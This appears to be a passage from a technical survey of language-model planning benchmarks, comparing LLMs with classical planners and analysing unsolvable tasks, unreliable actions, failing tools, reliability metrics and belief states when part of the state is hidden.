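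Kokel and colleagues tested 22 language models and OpenAI's o1 reasoning models. With worked examples and step-by-step reasoning, GPT-4o answered 78.4% of the multiple-choice questions correctly, and o1-preview answered 87.3%. GPT-4o did worst on validation, scoring 52.5% on four-option questions, where guessing would score 25%. The o1 models made no notable progress on the yes-or-no questions. These are all models from 2024.

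### New tasks from the planning competition

Corrêa and colleagues got very different results with later models and much harder tasks. They generated 360 new tasks, 45 in each of eight domains from the 2023 International Planning Competition, using the competition's size ranges. The Blocksworld tasks have up to 477 blocks, and some plans exceed 1,000 steps. For comparison, they ran three classical planners, each with 30 minutes and 8 GiB of memory per task. The strongest was Scorpion Maidu, which had won one of the competition's tracks.

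The table gives the number of tasks solved. In the "renamed" columns, random strings replace all names, which makes no difference to a classical planner.

| Domain | Scorpion Maidu | GPT-5 | GPT-5, renamed | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3.1 Pro, renamed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld | 29 | 21 | 12 | 34 | 31 |
| Childsnack (sandwiches for children with allergies) | 23 | 38 | 33 | 44 | 40 |
| Floortile (robots painting a floor) | 21 | 10 | 3 | 25 | 18 |
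| Miconic (an elevator) | 45 | 35 | 28 | 36 | 35 |
| Rovers (collecting samples and images) | 31 | 14 | 10 | 16 | 15 |
| Sokoban (pushing boxes) | 22 | 15 | 7 | 15 | 14 |
| Spanner (collecting tools to tighten nuts) | 30 | 45 | 38 | 45 | 44 |
| Transport (deliveries) | 33 | 27 | 21 | 30 | 34 |
| Total (of 360) | 234 | 205 | 152 | 245 | 231 |

Gemini 3.1 Pro's lead of 11 tasks depends on the choice of domains. The model beat the planner Scorpion Maidu by 21 tasks in Childsnack and 15 in Spanner, two domains where the same pattern of actions repeats many times, but lost by 15 in Rovers and 9 in Miconic. Without Childsnack, the planner would lead 211 to 201. A second run of the model could also change its total by several tasks, so "rival", the word used in the paper's title, is a good description of the result.

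The improvement between models is much larger than any such uncertainty. GPT-3.5 solved none of the 360 tasks, GPT-4.1 solved 20 and GPT-5 solved 205. On the renamed tasks, GPT-4.1 solved none, while Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 231, down from 245 on the originals.

Renaming doesn't fully prevent a model from using memorised material, because the model can still recognise a domain by its structure. Gemini's written reasoning shows that it consistently identified Blocksworld, Floortile, Sokoban and Transport, but never the other four domains. Renaming reduced the number of tasks it solved by seven in both groups, from 104 to 97 in the domains it recognised and from 141 to 134 in the others. If recognition were the main reason for its success, the loss should have been larger in the domains it failed to identify. Gemini did need more reasoning on renamed tasks, and sometimes reached the limit of 65,536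 tokens (short pieces of text).

Researchers have since used newer models in a different way, to write planning programs and heuristics. In *Provably Complete Generalized Planning with LLMs* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol wrote one program for each of 13 domains, meant to solve every task in that domain. The proof checker Lean accepted all 13 programs. For Transport, the model could not prove that its program always works, but the program solved every competition task in the easy and medium sets. In *LeanPlan* (2026), the same model wrote heuristics, which estimate the remaining cost of reaching the goal, and proved that they never overestimate it. An ordinary planner then uses such a heuristic to search for a lowest-cost plan.

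Both projects rely heavily on the classical assumptions. A proof can cover every task in a domain only because the PDDL file fixes everything an action can do. The projects also test programming and proving more than planning in the model's own text, so their results aren't directly comparable to Gemini's 245 solved tasks.

*MindTopo* (2026) tests a newer model more directly, using spatial puzzles. GPT-6 Astra averaged 49.8% on the planning puzzles. On the easy ones, it scored 81.9%, compared with 99.9% for humans. The model also averaged only 59.5% on puzzles that required spatial reasoning but no planning, so some of its planning failures probably came from misunderstanding the space.

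### Acting one step at a time

Corrêa and colleagues tested only offline planning. Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues compared offline planning with online acting, using the same 50 tasks for both. The tasks cover five domains, with ten tasks in each: Blocksworld, Gripper (a robot carrying balls between rooms), Logistics (trucks and aeroplanes), and two new domains, one on balancing server traffic and one on assigning hospital beds. In each domain, eight tasks are solvable, with shortest plans of 2 to 63 steps, and two are unsolvable.

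The researchers tested four models on 50 tasks, using six prompting methods offline and three agent designs online. This gave 1,800 episodes, 1,200 offline and 600 online. The table shows success on the 40 solvable tasks, except for the last column, which covers the ten unsolvable tasks across all nine methods.

| Model | Offline, asked directly | Best offline | Best online | Unsolvable cases recognised |
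|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 57.5% | 77.5% | 40.0% | 14 of 90 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 45.0% | 65.0% | 32.5% | 13 of 90 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 12.5% | 27.5% | 7.5% | 4 of 90 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite | 25.0% | 25.0% | 12.5% | 1 of 90 |

All four are older models that don't reason at length before answering. The researchers chose them because the prompting methods date from the same period and partly substitute for built-in reasoning. The results are therefore weak evidence about the models of late 2026. On the competition tasks, the improvement from GPT-4.1 to GPT-5 was far larger than any difference between prompting methods in this study.

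The best offline method for GPT-4o was chain-of-thought prompting, in which the model writes out its reasoning before the plan. With this method, GPT-4o solved 31 of 40 tasks, compared with 23 when asked directly. Tree of Thoughts, in which the model drafts several partial plans, scores them and continues with the best two, used about 22 times as many tokens as asking directly and did worse for three of the four models. With only 40 tasks and many comparisons, a difference had to be at least 25 percentage points to be statistically reliable, and no prompting method produced one that large.

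Online, the most successful design was ReAct, in which the model alternates between a short piece of reasoning and a tool call. Of the other two designs, one added notes about earlier malformed calls and the other added a critic that reviewed each proposed action. Neither beat ReAct for any model. The critic was a second call to the same model with the same history, and it could not inspect the state. It left the rate of inapplicable actions almost unchanged and used up calls, so 15% of attempts with the critic on solvable tasks ran out of budget, compared with 0.6% for ReAct.

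The agents inspected the current state before only 7.3% of their actions, although their instructions advised them to do so when unsure. An average episode had 5.8 actions and 0.5 state inspections. Inapplicable actions caused 84% of the failures on solvable tasks, and inspecting the state first would have exposed most of these errors.

An offline plan with one inapplicable step also fails, so the rule that an inapplicable action ends the episode probably does not explain the low online scores.

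### Why acting can't be harder here

Every model did worse online than offline, although Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues prove that an online agent can always match an offline planner. The proof constructs such an agent:

1. The agent makes four inspection calls, which return an overview of the task, the objects, the rules for each action and the current state. Together these contain everything in the offline prompt.
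2. It runs the offline planner privately on this information, with the same random choices, and so gets the same answer.
3. If the answer is UNSOLVABLE, the agent submits that.
4. Otherwise it executes the steps of the plan in order, without looking at anything in between, and submits.

A wrong offline answer scores 0, so the agent can't do worse. If the answer is a valid plan, each action is applicable and leads to the same next state as in the validator, so the agent reaches the goal in the same number of actions and gets the same score.

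The agent needs 4 + |π| + 1 calls for a plan of length |π|. The limit of 20 or 3L calls, where L is the length of the shortest plan, is always enough for a shortest plan, because L + 5 is at most 20 when L is 15 or less, and 3L is greater than L + 5 when L is more than 15. The limit also allows detours, so in the parcel task, where L = 4, the agent could execute a plan of up to 15 steps.

The proof uses the classical assumptions at specific points.

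| Part of the proof | What it needs | How it could fail in the parcel task |
|---|---|---|
| Four calls replace the offline prompt | Full observability and known rules | The agent sees only room B and doesn't know where the parcel is. |
| The calls do no harm | Free inspection | Each look uses battery power that the robot needs for the delivery. |
| The state is still the same after the private planning | Static world | The door to A closes while the agent is thinking. |
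| "Unsolvable" is still true when the agent submits it | Static world | Somebody unlocks the only door to A. |
| The agent can execute the plan without looking | Determinism and a static world | The gripper slips, or somebody moves the parcel. |

Inspection is free here in that it leaves the state unchanged and doesn't lower the score, because the length score counts only actions. Each inspection does use up a call, but the limit leaves room for four. If inspection took time or money, an offline planner would have an advantage, since it gets the same information from the prompt without inspecting.

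When all these assumptions hold, the gap must be due to the agent, but the agent includes the program that runs the model as well as the model itself. The proposition shows that some agent could close the gap, but not that ReAct could. ReAct gives the model the task in pieces, through replies to tool calls, and asks for one action at a time. A developer could close the gap without changing the model by having the program read everything first and then ask for a complete plan.

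The lack of inspection can't be the whole explanation either, because offline planners never inspect anything and still do better. Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues suspect that the agents commit to actions too confidently, before they have a complete plan. The episodes are consistent with this, but the researchers did not test it, for instance by forcing an agent to plan first.

### Plans without a validator

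Sun and colleagues seem to find the opposite. Their benchmark has 4,209 cases from 22 areas, some with images or video, and tests both complete plans and next steps. GPT-4o got 19.5% of complete plans right and 57.6% of next steps. All 12 models did better on next steps, though GPT-5's gap was small (74.5% on complete plans and 77.4% on next steps).

The two studies measure different things. In the next-step test, the model reads the record of a partly completed task and predicts the next one to three actions. These actions aren't executed, so the model doesn't have to continue from its own earlier mistakes. An online agent has to get every step right. If a model chose correctly 57.6% of the time and its errors were independent, it would get five steps in a row right about 6% of the time.

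The tasks also have no formal model, so another language model, rather than a validator, judges the answers. This lets Sun and colleagues test everyday requests that nobody has written in PDDL, but the judge can be wrong. They state that the benchmark does not model random outcomes or an agent's changing beliefs about the state.

One of their settings comes closer to an uncertain world, because a tool returns an error and the model has to switch to a substitute. Gemini 3 Pro switched in 78% of 300 cases and GPT-4o in 42.3%, while Gemini 2.5 Flash called the broken tool again in 24.3%. However, the test covers only a single decision, and the error message reveals the failure to the model.

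### Tasks with no solution

The suite of Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues includes unsolvable tasks, which a planner that always produces a plan will get wrong. Each was made by slightly changing a solvable task. One lacks a truck in the destination city, another has a server with too little capacity, and another asks for blocks to be stacked in a loop. The models recognised only 32 of 360 such cases (8.9%), and 13 of the 22 recognised offline were attempts at the same Gripper task, in which the robot can never pick anything up. In 1,440 attempts at solvable tasks, the models wrongly declared a task unsolvable only once.

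Models refuse much more often in Sun and colleagues' 400 unsolvable cases, 100 for each of four reasons. The table shows the percentage of cases that each model refused.

| Model | Contradictory requirements | Missing information | Missing tool | Missing image or video |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 80 | 40 | 75 | 89 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 65 | 43 | 65 | 16 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 72 | 19 | 16 | 53 |
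| GPT-4o | 78 | 39 | 30 | 64 |

GPT-4o refused 53% of these cases but recognised only 8 of 60 (13%) offline in the PDDL suite. This is probably because the contradictions in Sun and colleagues' cases are often explicit in the text, whereas seeing that the missing truck matters requires working out that every route needs it. Two of the four reasons, missing information and a missing image, also have no counterpart in classical planning, because a solution may exist that the model doesn't know enough to find.

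It is unclear how much longer reasoning helps models handle unsolvable tasks. Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues cite a 2024 result in which o1-preview recognised only 27% of unsolvable Blocksworld tasks, and another study in which training for reasoning made models worse at declining unanswerable questions. But longer reasoning helped in *TRIAGE* (2026), where ten models had to divide a limited number of tokens among questions, some of them unanswerable. The average share of unanswerable questions to which they gave no tokens rose from 0.26 to 0.47.

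Training models directly to detect unsolvable problems may work better. In *Learning the Boundary of Solvability* (2025), a 4-billion-parameter model trained this way detected 87.5% of the unsolvable problems in its test, more than much larger models did. Neither experiment used classical planning tasks.

### Reading a high or a low score

A high score on new tasks with renamed symbols is good evidence that a model can search for a sequence of actions and track the state under known rules. GPT-5 produced one valid plan of 1,729 steps for the elevator domain, which it could hardly have done by guessing. But if each step had a one-in-a-thousand chance of failing, all 1,729 would succeed only about 18% of the time. The score does not measure whether the model would notice a failed step, because none ever failed.

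A low score on these benchmarks is easier to interpret than one on most tests of agents, because bad luck in the environment, hidden facts and other agents can't have caused it. It can still result from unfamiliar names, a poor description of the task, an unreadable answer or a badly designed agent. The validator's report helps to narrow down the cause. When Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite was asked directly, 45% of its plans for solvable tasks contained only applicable actions, but just 25% reached the goal, so 20% followed the rules and still missed it. With chain-of-thought prompting, GPT-4o's figures were 80% and 77.5%, so nearly all of its failed plans included an action that the rules did not allow.

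## What changes when actions can fail?

Suppose the robot's gripper sometimes slips. The robot can still observe the whole state, including whether it is holding the parcel, and nothing changes unless it acts, so only the assumption of determinism fails.

Planning researchers describe an unreliable action in one of two ways. A nondeterministic action has a set of possible outcomes, so γ(s, a) returns a set of states instead of a single one. A probabilistic action also gives each outcome a probability, which turns the task into a Markov decision process. Aminof, Nguyen and Rubin (2026), in *FONDANT*, write nondeterministic actions much as PDDL does, but with several alternative effects. Picking up the parcel in A then has two:

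| Outcome | Facts added | Facts deleted | Probability, if known |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success | `parcel-held` | `parcel-at A` | 0.8 |
| Slip | none | none | 0.2 |

A set of outcomes is enough if nobody has measured the probabilities, or if the robot must succeed whatever happens.

### Policies instead of lists

A fixed list of actions can't react to a slip. Adding a spare pick-up to the list doesn't help under a validator's rules, because the spare is not applicable if the first pick-up worked. The longer list succeeds only if the gripper slips once and then holds, which happens 0.2 × 0.8 = 16% of the time. The robot needs a policy:

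| State | Action |
|---|---|
| Parcel on the floor of A, robot in B | Move to A |
| Parcel on the floor of A, robot in A | Pick up |
| Parcel held, robot in A | Move to B |
| Parcel held, robot in B | Put down |
| Parcel on the floor of B | Stop |

This policy retries failed actions without a special rule for doing so, because a failure leaves the state unchanged and the table lists the same action for that state.

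Policies differ in what they guarantee. Sardiña (2025), in *AI Classical and Non-deterministic Planning*, a set of lecture slides, defines three types.

| Type | Condition | Parcel task in which the best policy is of this type |
|---|---|---|
| Strong | Every possible run reaches the goal within a fixed number of steps | A slip knocks the parcel through the door into B, where it was going anyway. |
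| Strong cyclic | The goal stays reachable from every state the policy can lead to | A slip leaves the parcel where it was. |
| Weak | At least one possible run reaches the goal | A slip breaks the parcel. |

A planner can find the states that have a strong policy by working backwards from the goal, as Aminof and colleagues describe. It starts with the goal states and keeps adding any state in which some action leads into the set whatever its outcome. With the harmless slip, the set starts with the three states in which the parcel is on the floor of B. The three states in which the robot holds the parcel join next, because moving and putting down are reliable. The process stops there, with 6 of the 12 states, because in the other 6 the parcel is on the floor of A or C and a slip could always leave it there. If the planner instead adds any state in which some action has at least one possible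 outcome in the set, all 12 states join, so every state has at least a weak policy.

For tasks without a strong policy, Aminof and colleagues compute a "best-effort" policy, which always exists. A policy is best-effort if no other policy succeeds in all the same circumstances and in some others. This definition ignores probabilities, so a policy that works one time in ten can qualify alongside one that works nine times in ten, if each sometimes succeeds where the other fails.

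A strong cyclic policy also depends on an assumption about the environment that planning researchers call fairness. Sardiña calls a run unfair if it keeps returning to some state forever, but one possible outcome of the action chosen there eventually stops occurring. If each pick-up has an independent 80% chance of working, the probability that the robot's grip slips forever is zero, but if the gripper's motor has burned out, the robot will retry forever. Similarly, retrying a call to a software tool may work if the server timed out, but not if it has been switched off.

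When the probabilities are known, a planner can look for the policy most likely to reach the goal. If several policies are certain to reach it, the planner usually looks for the one with the lowest expected cost, such as the number of steps.

### Can a failure be undone?

If a slip does no harm, an agent delivers the parcel 80% of the time with one try and 1 − 0.2³ = 99.2% of the time with up to three. If a slip breaks the parcel, no agent can do better than 80%. A score of 80% is therefore poor when slips are harmless but the best possible when they break the parcel, even though the gripper fails equally often in both cases.

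The difference grows with the length of the task. Suppose a task has ten steps, and each attempt at a step works with probability 0.8. If a single failure ends the task, the agent finishes 0.8¹⁰ = 10.7% of the time. If failures only cost an action, the result depends on how many actions the test allows:

| Actions allowed | Chance of completing all ten steps |
|---|---|
| 10 | 10.7% |
| 12 | 55.8% |
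| 15 | 93.9% |
| 20 | 99.9% |

In many real tasks, an agent can undo some failures but not others. Let *p* be the chance that an attempt works and *d* the chance that it does irreversible damage. An agent that can retry as often as it likes gets through *n* steps with probability (*p* / (*p* + *d*))ⁿ. With *p* = 0.8 and *d* = 0.1, half of all failures are irreversible, and the agent finishes ten steps only 31% of the time. With *d* = 0.01, it finishes 88% of the time. If 20% of actions fail, the chance of finishing ten steps can be anywhere from 11% to nearly 100%, so readers can tell little about a test's difficulty from the failure rate unless the designers also state whether the agent can recover and how many actions it has.

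### Planning as if nothing could go wrong

If retrying always works, an agent hardly needs to reason about probability at all. Planning researchers discovered this in 2004, when FF-Replan, a program by Sungwook Yoon, Alan Fern and Robert Givan, won the first probabilistic planning competition. It works as follows:

1. Turn each probabilistic action into a deterministic one, for example by keeping only its likeliest outcome.
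2. Give the resulting classical task to FF, an ordinary classical planner.
3. Execute the plan until an action has an unexpected result.
4. Make a new plan from the state that was actually reached.

The planner FF plans as though the gripper always holds, and if the parcel slips, it makes a new plan to pick the parcel up again. When the slip is harmless, this method produces the ideal policy. It is close to what Shakey's execution monitor did in 1971.

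Iain Little and Sylvie Thiébaux replied in 2007 that a planner could ignore risk in the competition's problems and lose little, because few mistakes had serious consequences. They proposed problems in which such a planner would do badly. In one, a person stranded on a roof can climb down at once, with some chance of a fatal fall, or call for help and wait for a ladder.

The parcel task becomes such a problem if slips break the parcel and a padded tray lies in C. A robot that fetches the tray first never breaks the parcel, but its plan has seven steps: move to C, take the tray, move to B, move to A, pick up the parcel, move to B, put it down. The direct plan has four steps and works 80% of the time. In FF-Replan's deterministic version of the task, both plans are certain to succeed, so FF will normally choose the shorter one. Replanning can't help after the parcel breaks, because that state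 is a dead end, meaning that no plan leads from it to the goal.

Another version of FF-Replan replaced each action with several deterministic ones, one for each possible outcome. The planner could then choose "pick up successfully" over "pick up and break", so it would still ignore the tray.

Adding harmless failures to a classical task shows whether a language-model agent notices them and tries again, but not whether it weighs risks. To test that, the task needs dead ends that a more careful agent could avoid.

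### Blocksworld with unreliable actions

*PlanU* (Deng, Deng and colleagues, 2025) modifies Blocksworld so that each of the four actions fails 20% of the time, leaving the blocks as they were. The shortest plans for its 401 tasks have two, four, six or eight steps. An agent that writes a shortest plan and never retries therefore has an expected success rate of at most 0.8², 0.8⁴, 0.8⁶ or 0.8⁸, depending on the plan's length. The table compares these limits with the success rates of two models, the small Mistral-7B and the much stronger GPT-4.1.

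| Model and method | 2 steps | 4 steps | 6 steps | 8 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Ceiling without retries* | *0.64* | *0.41* | *0.26* | *0.17* |
| Mistral-7B, chain of thought | 0.51 | 0.28 | 0.13 | 0.00 |
| Mistral-7B, PlanU | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.56 | 0.22 |
| GPT-4.1, chain of thought | 0.54 | 0.38 | 0.22 | 0.06 |
| GPT-4.1, Tree of Thoughts | 0.60 | 0.42 | 0.24 | 0.08 |
| GPT-4.1, RAP | 1.00 | 0.76 | 0.34 | 0.23 |
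| GPT-4.1, PlanU | 1.00 | 0.82 | 0.65 | 0.39 |

RAP and PlanU both use Monte Carlo tree search, which tries many sequences of actions and spends more effort on the promising ones. RAP stores an average value for each action, while PlanU stores a distribution of possible results and also favours states it has rarely visited.

The scores for chain of thought and Tree of Thoughts look like those of agents that never retry. Across the six models that Deng and colleagues tested, only GPT-4.1's 0.42 on four-step tasks is above the ceiling, and the excess is well within the error margin. Dividing GPT-4.1's chain-of-thought scores by the ceilings suggests that it wrote correct plans for about 85%, 93%, 84% and 38% of tasks, from the shortest tasks to the longest, assuming that it wrote the shortest possible plans and stuck to them. If so, unreliable actions caused most of its failures on tasks of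 up to six steps, and poor planning caused most of those on eight-step tasks.

Whether these agents could have retried depends on what they saw. In describing the Blocksworld test, Deng and colleagues do not specify whether the two methods received the result of each action, but they do state that another baseline, DeLLMa, used no feedback. DeLLMa's sample prompt describes the environment as partly observable, has the model imagine hidden factors such as grip strength, and then asks for a complete plan. With Mistral-7B, DeLLMa scored 0.60 on two-step tasks but 0.09 on four-step ones.

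PlanU had far more information. During its search, it executes actions in the real environment, observes the results and receives a reward for reaching the goal, then starts again from the initial state, so it practises on the task it has to solve. It also used about 26 times as many tokens as chain of thought on a cooking task. PlanU's advantage in Blocksworld could therefore come from feedback and practice as much as from its handling of uncertainty. A language-model version of FF-Replan, which observes each result and plans again, would be a better baseline, because replanning works best when failures are harmless, as they are here.

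In a cleaner example from the paper, an investor can buy stock A, which always earns 0.9, or stock B, which earns 1 with probability 0.6 and otherwise nothing. B earns 0.6 on average, so A is better. RAP samples a language model's prediction several times and keeps the most frequent one, so it treats B as a certain profit of 1 and ranks it above A. FF-Replan makes the same mistake when it keeps only the most likely outcome. PlanU learns that B is worth 0.6 and buys A. Retrying would not fix RAP's choice, because its model of the stock is wrong.

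### Tools that fail

Most tests of stronger models use failing software tools instead of failing grippers. *When Tools Fail* (Zhu, Ma and colleagues, 2026) introduces *ToolMaze*, a benchmark of 400 tasks that require chains of tool calls, such as looking up a share price, converting it to euros and emailing the result. The benchmark makes a tool fail in one of four ways. The failure is either visible (such as an error message) or silent (such as a plausible but wrong number), and either temporary, affecting only the first call, or permanent.

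The table shows the percentage of tasks that two models completed, with the standard prompt and with one that warned them about failures.

| Model | No failure | Visible, temporary | Visible, permanent | Silent, temporary | Silent, permanent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 77 | 49 | 27 | 5.75 | 6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, warned | 76.25 | 75.5 | 39.5 | 27.75 | 25.25 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 71.25 | 59.75 | 30 | 6.75 | 9 |
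| Gemini 3.1 Pro, warned | 68.75 | 65.25 | 42.5 | 43.25 | 34 |

After a visible, temporary failure, the agent only has to repeat the call. Claude Sonnet 4.6 lost 28 percentage points in this setting but almost none with the warning, so it could recover but often didn't without being warned. Permanent failures are harder because repeating the call is useless. The agent has to find another route to the goal or, in tasks with only one route, stop properly. GPT-5.5's average over the four kinds of failure rose from 31.2% to 43.6% with the warning.

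Silent failures lowered scores the most, but they violate the assumption of full observability as well as determinism. An agent that receives a wrong number with no sign of error doesn't know the true state, so its low score reflects both the unreliable tool and the missing information.

*ToolMaze* is deterministic. It fixes the failures for each task in advance, and an agent that makes the same calls receives the same injected errors. The agent is not told which tool will fail, so the benchmark tests recovery from surprises. An agent can do well on it without weighing any probabilities.

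*Hell or High Water* (Wang, Hager and colleagues, 2025) also focuses on permanent failures. Each of its 830 questions has at least two solutions that use different functions from a library of 4,450. The benchmark can disable a function when the agent calls it, but another solution always remains. A perfect agent would therefore lose no accuracy, but all the models tested, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash, lost some. They often failed to pursue an alternative even when the researchers gave them fewer functions to search through.

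The type of failure also helps explain why two 2026 studies reached very different results. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, with a 20% chance of tool and connection faults. Most models kept nearly all of their normal accuracy. *Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults* (Iannillo and Owotogbe, 2026) mainly used permanent faults, and the average score fell from 8.08 to 3.23 out of 10. Of the two models it tested, the one with 120 billion parameters kept no larger a share of its score than the one with 20 billion.

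The models and tasks also differed, so this comparison can't prove that permanence caused the difference in results. But it is consistent with the gripper calculation. If each call fails independently with probability 0.2, at least one of three calls will almost always succeed, whereas retrying doesn't help when a tool is permanently unavailable.

A single benchmark can include failures that need different responses. *ReliabilityBench* (2026) uses a random draw at every tool call to inject faults. At a fault rate of 0.2, some faults return an error message and others return an altered answer. An agent can sensibly retry after an error message, but it has no reason to retry if it trusts an altered answer.

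### Scoring repeated trials

If a model writes out a complete policy for a small task with known probabilities, a program can calculate the exact chance of success from the graph of states. Most agents choose only one action at a time, so researchers have to run them repeatedly to estimate that chance.

The average success rate hides how the failures are distributed. A customer who uses an agent every day may care more about pass^k (read "pass hat k"), the probability that *k* independent trials of the same task all succeed, averaged over tasks. Rabanser and colleagues credit this measure to tau-bench, the customer-service benchmark that Yao and colleagues introduced in 2024. A similar-looking measure, pass@k, is the probability that at least one of *k* trials succeeds. All three agents below have an average success rate of 80%:

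| Success rates on individual tasks | pass^4 | pass@4 |
|---|---|---|
| 80% on every task | 41% | 99.8% |
| 100% on half the tasks, 60% on the other half | 56% | 98.7% |
| 100% on four fifths of the tasks, 0% on the rest | 80% | 80% |

The values in the middle row are (1 + 0.6⁴)/2 and (1 + 1 − 0.4⁴)/2. The average alone gives only a minimum for pass^4, 0.8⁴ ≈ 41%, not its exact value.

Researchers have to estimate pass^k from a limited number of runs. Suppose an agent succeeds in four of five runs on a task. Only one of the five ways to choose four runs leaves out the failure, so the estimate of pass^4 for the task is 1/5, or 20%. Raising the observed success rate to the fourth power would give 41%, but this method overestimates pass^4 on average.

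Rabanser and colleagues also measure consistency by running each task five times and computing (2*p* − 1)², where *p* is the share of runs that succeeded. The result is 1 if the agent always succeeds or always fails and 0 if it succeeds half the time. Consistency was low for all 15 models, and smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Even a perfect record over a few runs does not show that an agent is reliable. *Capable but Unreliable* (2026) uses data from 22 models on 108 tasks, with three runs each. A model with an 80% chance of success on a task would pass all three runs 51% of the time.

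Unreliable actions change what counts as a good pass^k. If a slip breaks the parcel and there is no tray, even the best possible agent has a pass^4 of 41% and a consistency of 0.36, so a low value is evidence against an agent only if another policy would have scored higher.

### Separating the two sources of randomness

Suppose the gripper slips in 20% of pickups, each slip breaks the parcel, and the model omits the pickup step in 10% of its attempts. The success rate is then 0.9 × 0.8 = 72%. We can't tell from this figure alone whether the model or the gripper causes most of the failures.

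A researcher can find out by deciding in advance whether the gripper will slip and running the model many times under each condition. If the gripper holds, the model succeeds 90% of the time. If it slips, the model never succeeds. The total variance of the result, where success counts as 1 and failure as 0, is 0.72 × 0.28 = 0.2016, and it splits into two parts:

- The model contributes the average variance under a fixed condition, 0.8 × (0.9 × 0.1) = 0.072, or 36% of the total.
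- The gripper contributes the variance between the two conditions, 0.9² × 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.1296, or 64%.

The researcher has to tie each outcome to an attempted action rather than a step number. If the rule is "the gripper slips at step 2", an agent that inspects the room first and picks up the parcel at step 3 will avoid the slip by accident. Changing the rule to "the gripper slips at the first attempt to pick up the parcel" exposes every agent that tries to pick it up to the same failure. Zhu and colleagues use a similar rule, in which the first tool the agent calls fails when several can do the same job. Comparing two agents under identical failures also takes fewer runs, because neither can have better luck than the other.

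Setting the model's temperature to 0 doesn't fully remove variation between runs. Rabanser and colleagues used this setting wherever the provider allowed it and still saw large differences, which they attribute to causes such as rounding errors and changing server loads. Reasoning models don't offer the setting, so those ran with their defaults. The environments weren't fully fixed either. In one benchmark the agents browse the web, and in the other they talk to a simulated customer, so some of the measured inconsistency may come from the environments rather than the agents.

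*AgentCheck* (Mazumder and Lia, 2026) describes a program that controls the responses of real tools by first recording them all in a normal run. It then runs the agent again with one response changed, for example to a week-old value, and replays the other recorded responses when the agent makes matching calls. The best of five agents passed 105 of 120 such scenarios and the weakest passed 77. The agents failed mostly because they confidently used a wrong value. If an agent makes a call that doesn't match the recording, the program sends it to the live tool, whose response may vary from run to run.

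## What changes when part of the state is hidden?

Suppose the gripper again works every time, but the robot doesn't know where the parcel is. The parcel is in A with probability 0.7 and in C with probability 0.3. The robot starts in B and sees the parcel only when it enters the room the parcel is in. Every action still has one outcome and nothing moves by itself, so only the assumption of full observability fails.

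### Observations and belief states

An observation is information that depends on the state but may not determine it. *Causal Belief Decomposition for Planning with Sensing* (2019) uses a sensor function O(s, a) to give the observation the agent receives for each state and action. When the robot enters A, it observes either a parcel or an empty room. At the start, it observes an empty room in B whether the parcel is in A or C.

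The agent therefore needs a belief state, the set of states it thinks possible, with probabilities if it has them. The robot's first belief state contains two of the 12 states, one with the parcel in A (0.7) and one with the parcel in C (0.3). After each action, the agent can update these probabilities with Bayes' rule, which Chattopadhayay and Halder (2026), in *Belief-State Engine*, write in two stages:

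1. Prediction: b̄(s′) = Σₛ T(s′ | s, a) · b(s)
2. Correction: b′(s′) = Z(o | s′, a) · b̄(s′) / Σₛ″ Z(o | s″, a) · b̄(s″)

Here b(s) is the current probability of state s, T(s′ | s, a) is the probability that action a leads from s to s′, and Z(o | s′, a) is the probability of observing o in s′ after action a. The prediction stage uses b and T to calculate the probability of each state after the action. The correction stage multiplies each of these probabilities by Z(o | s′, a), then rescales the results so that they add up to 1.

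Suppose the robot moves to A and sees no parcel. Prediction updates the robot's position and leaves the probabilities at 0.7 for A and 0.3 for C. With a perfect camera, seeing no parcel is impossible if the parcel is in A and certain if it is in C, so correction changes the probabilities to 0 and 1. If the camera misses a parcel 10% of the time, the products are 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.07 for A and 0.3 × 1 = 0.3 for C. Dividing each by their sum gives 0.19 and 0.81. A second empty picture lowers the probability of A to 0.02 if the camera's errors are independent.

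The first published version of Chattopadhayay and Halder's algorithm left out the prediction stage. As they explain in the later paper, leaving it out gives wrong probabilities whenever an action can change the state.

A policy for a partly hidden world also needs memory. If the robot finds A empty and returns to B, it sees what it saw at the start. A rule based only on the latest observation would send it to A again, and it would repeat the trip forever. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) gives a minimal example in which two states look identical but need different actions. Any fixed response to the observation fails, but an agent that acts at random eventually succeeds. A policy that maps belief states to actions avoids the problem because finding A empty changes the robot's belief, even though B looks the same when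 it returns.

### Searching for the parcel

The robot's best plan contains a branch:

1. Move to A.
2. If the parcel is there, pick it up, move to B and put it down.
3. If not, move to B, move to C, pick up the parcel, move to B and put it down.

Planning with such branches is called contingent planning. If actions and observations are deterministic, each initial state determines exactly one path through the plan, according to *Replanning in Domains with Partial Information and Sensing Actions* (2014). The parcel plan has two paths, one with four steps and one with six.

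| Policy | Parcel in A (70%) | Parcel in C (30%) | Average steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Try A first | 4 | 6 | 4.6 |
| Try C first | 6 | 4 | 5.4 |
| Know the location | 4 | 4 | 4.0 |

This causes a problem for the length score that Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues use (shortest length divided by actual length). Someone who can see the whole state will always find a four-step plan. An agent that tries A first scores 1 in 70% of trials and 4/6 in the other 30%, for an average of 0.90. No agent with the same information can do better, so the missing 0.10 is not evidence of poor planning.

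A single trial can give the worse of two agents a higher score. If the parcel happens to be in C, an agent that tries C first scores 1, while one that sensibly tries A first scores 0.67. Over many trials, the agent that tries C first averages 0.77.

The gap grows with the number of hiding places. If B had ten neighbouring rooms and the parcel were equally likely to be in any of them, the best agent would need 13 steps on average and score only 0.40. A fair comparison uses the best policy available to an agent with the same observations. In the original task, that policy takes 4.6 steps on average, and trying C first takes 17% more.

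### Planning without looking

If the robot can't observe anything, it needs a conformant plan, which *Compiling Uncertainty Away in Conformant Planning Problems with Bounded Width* (2014) defines as a list of actions that is a valid classical plan for every possible initial state.

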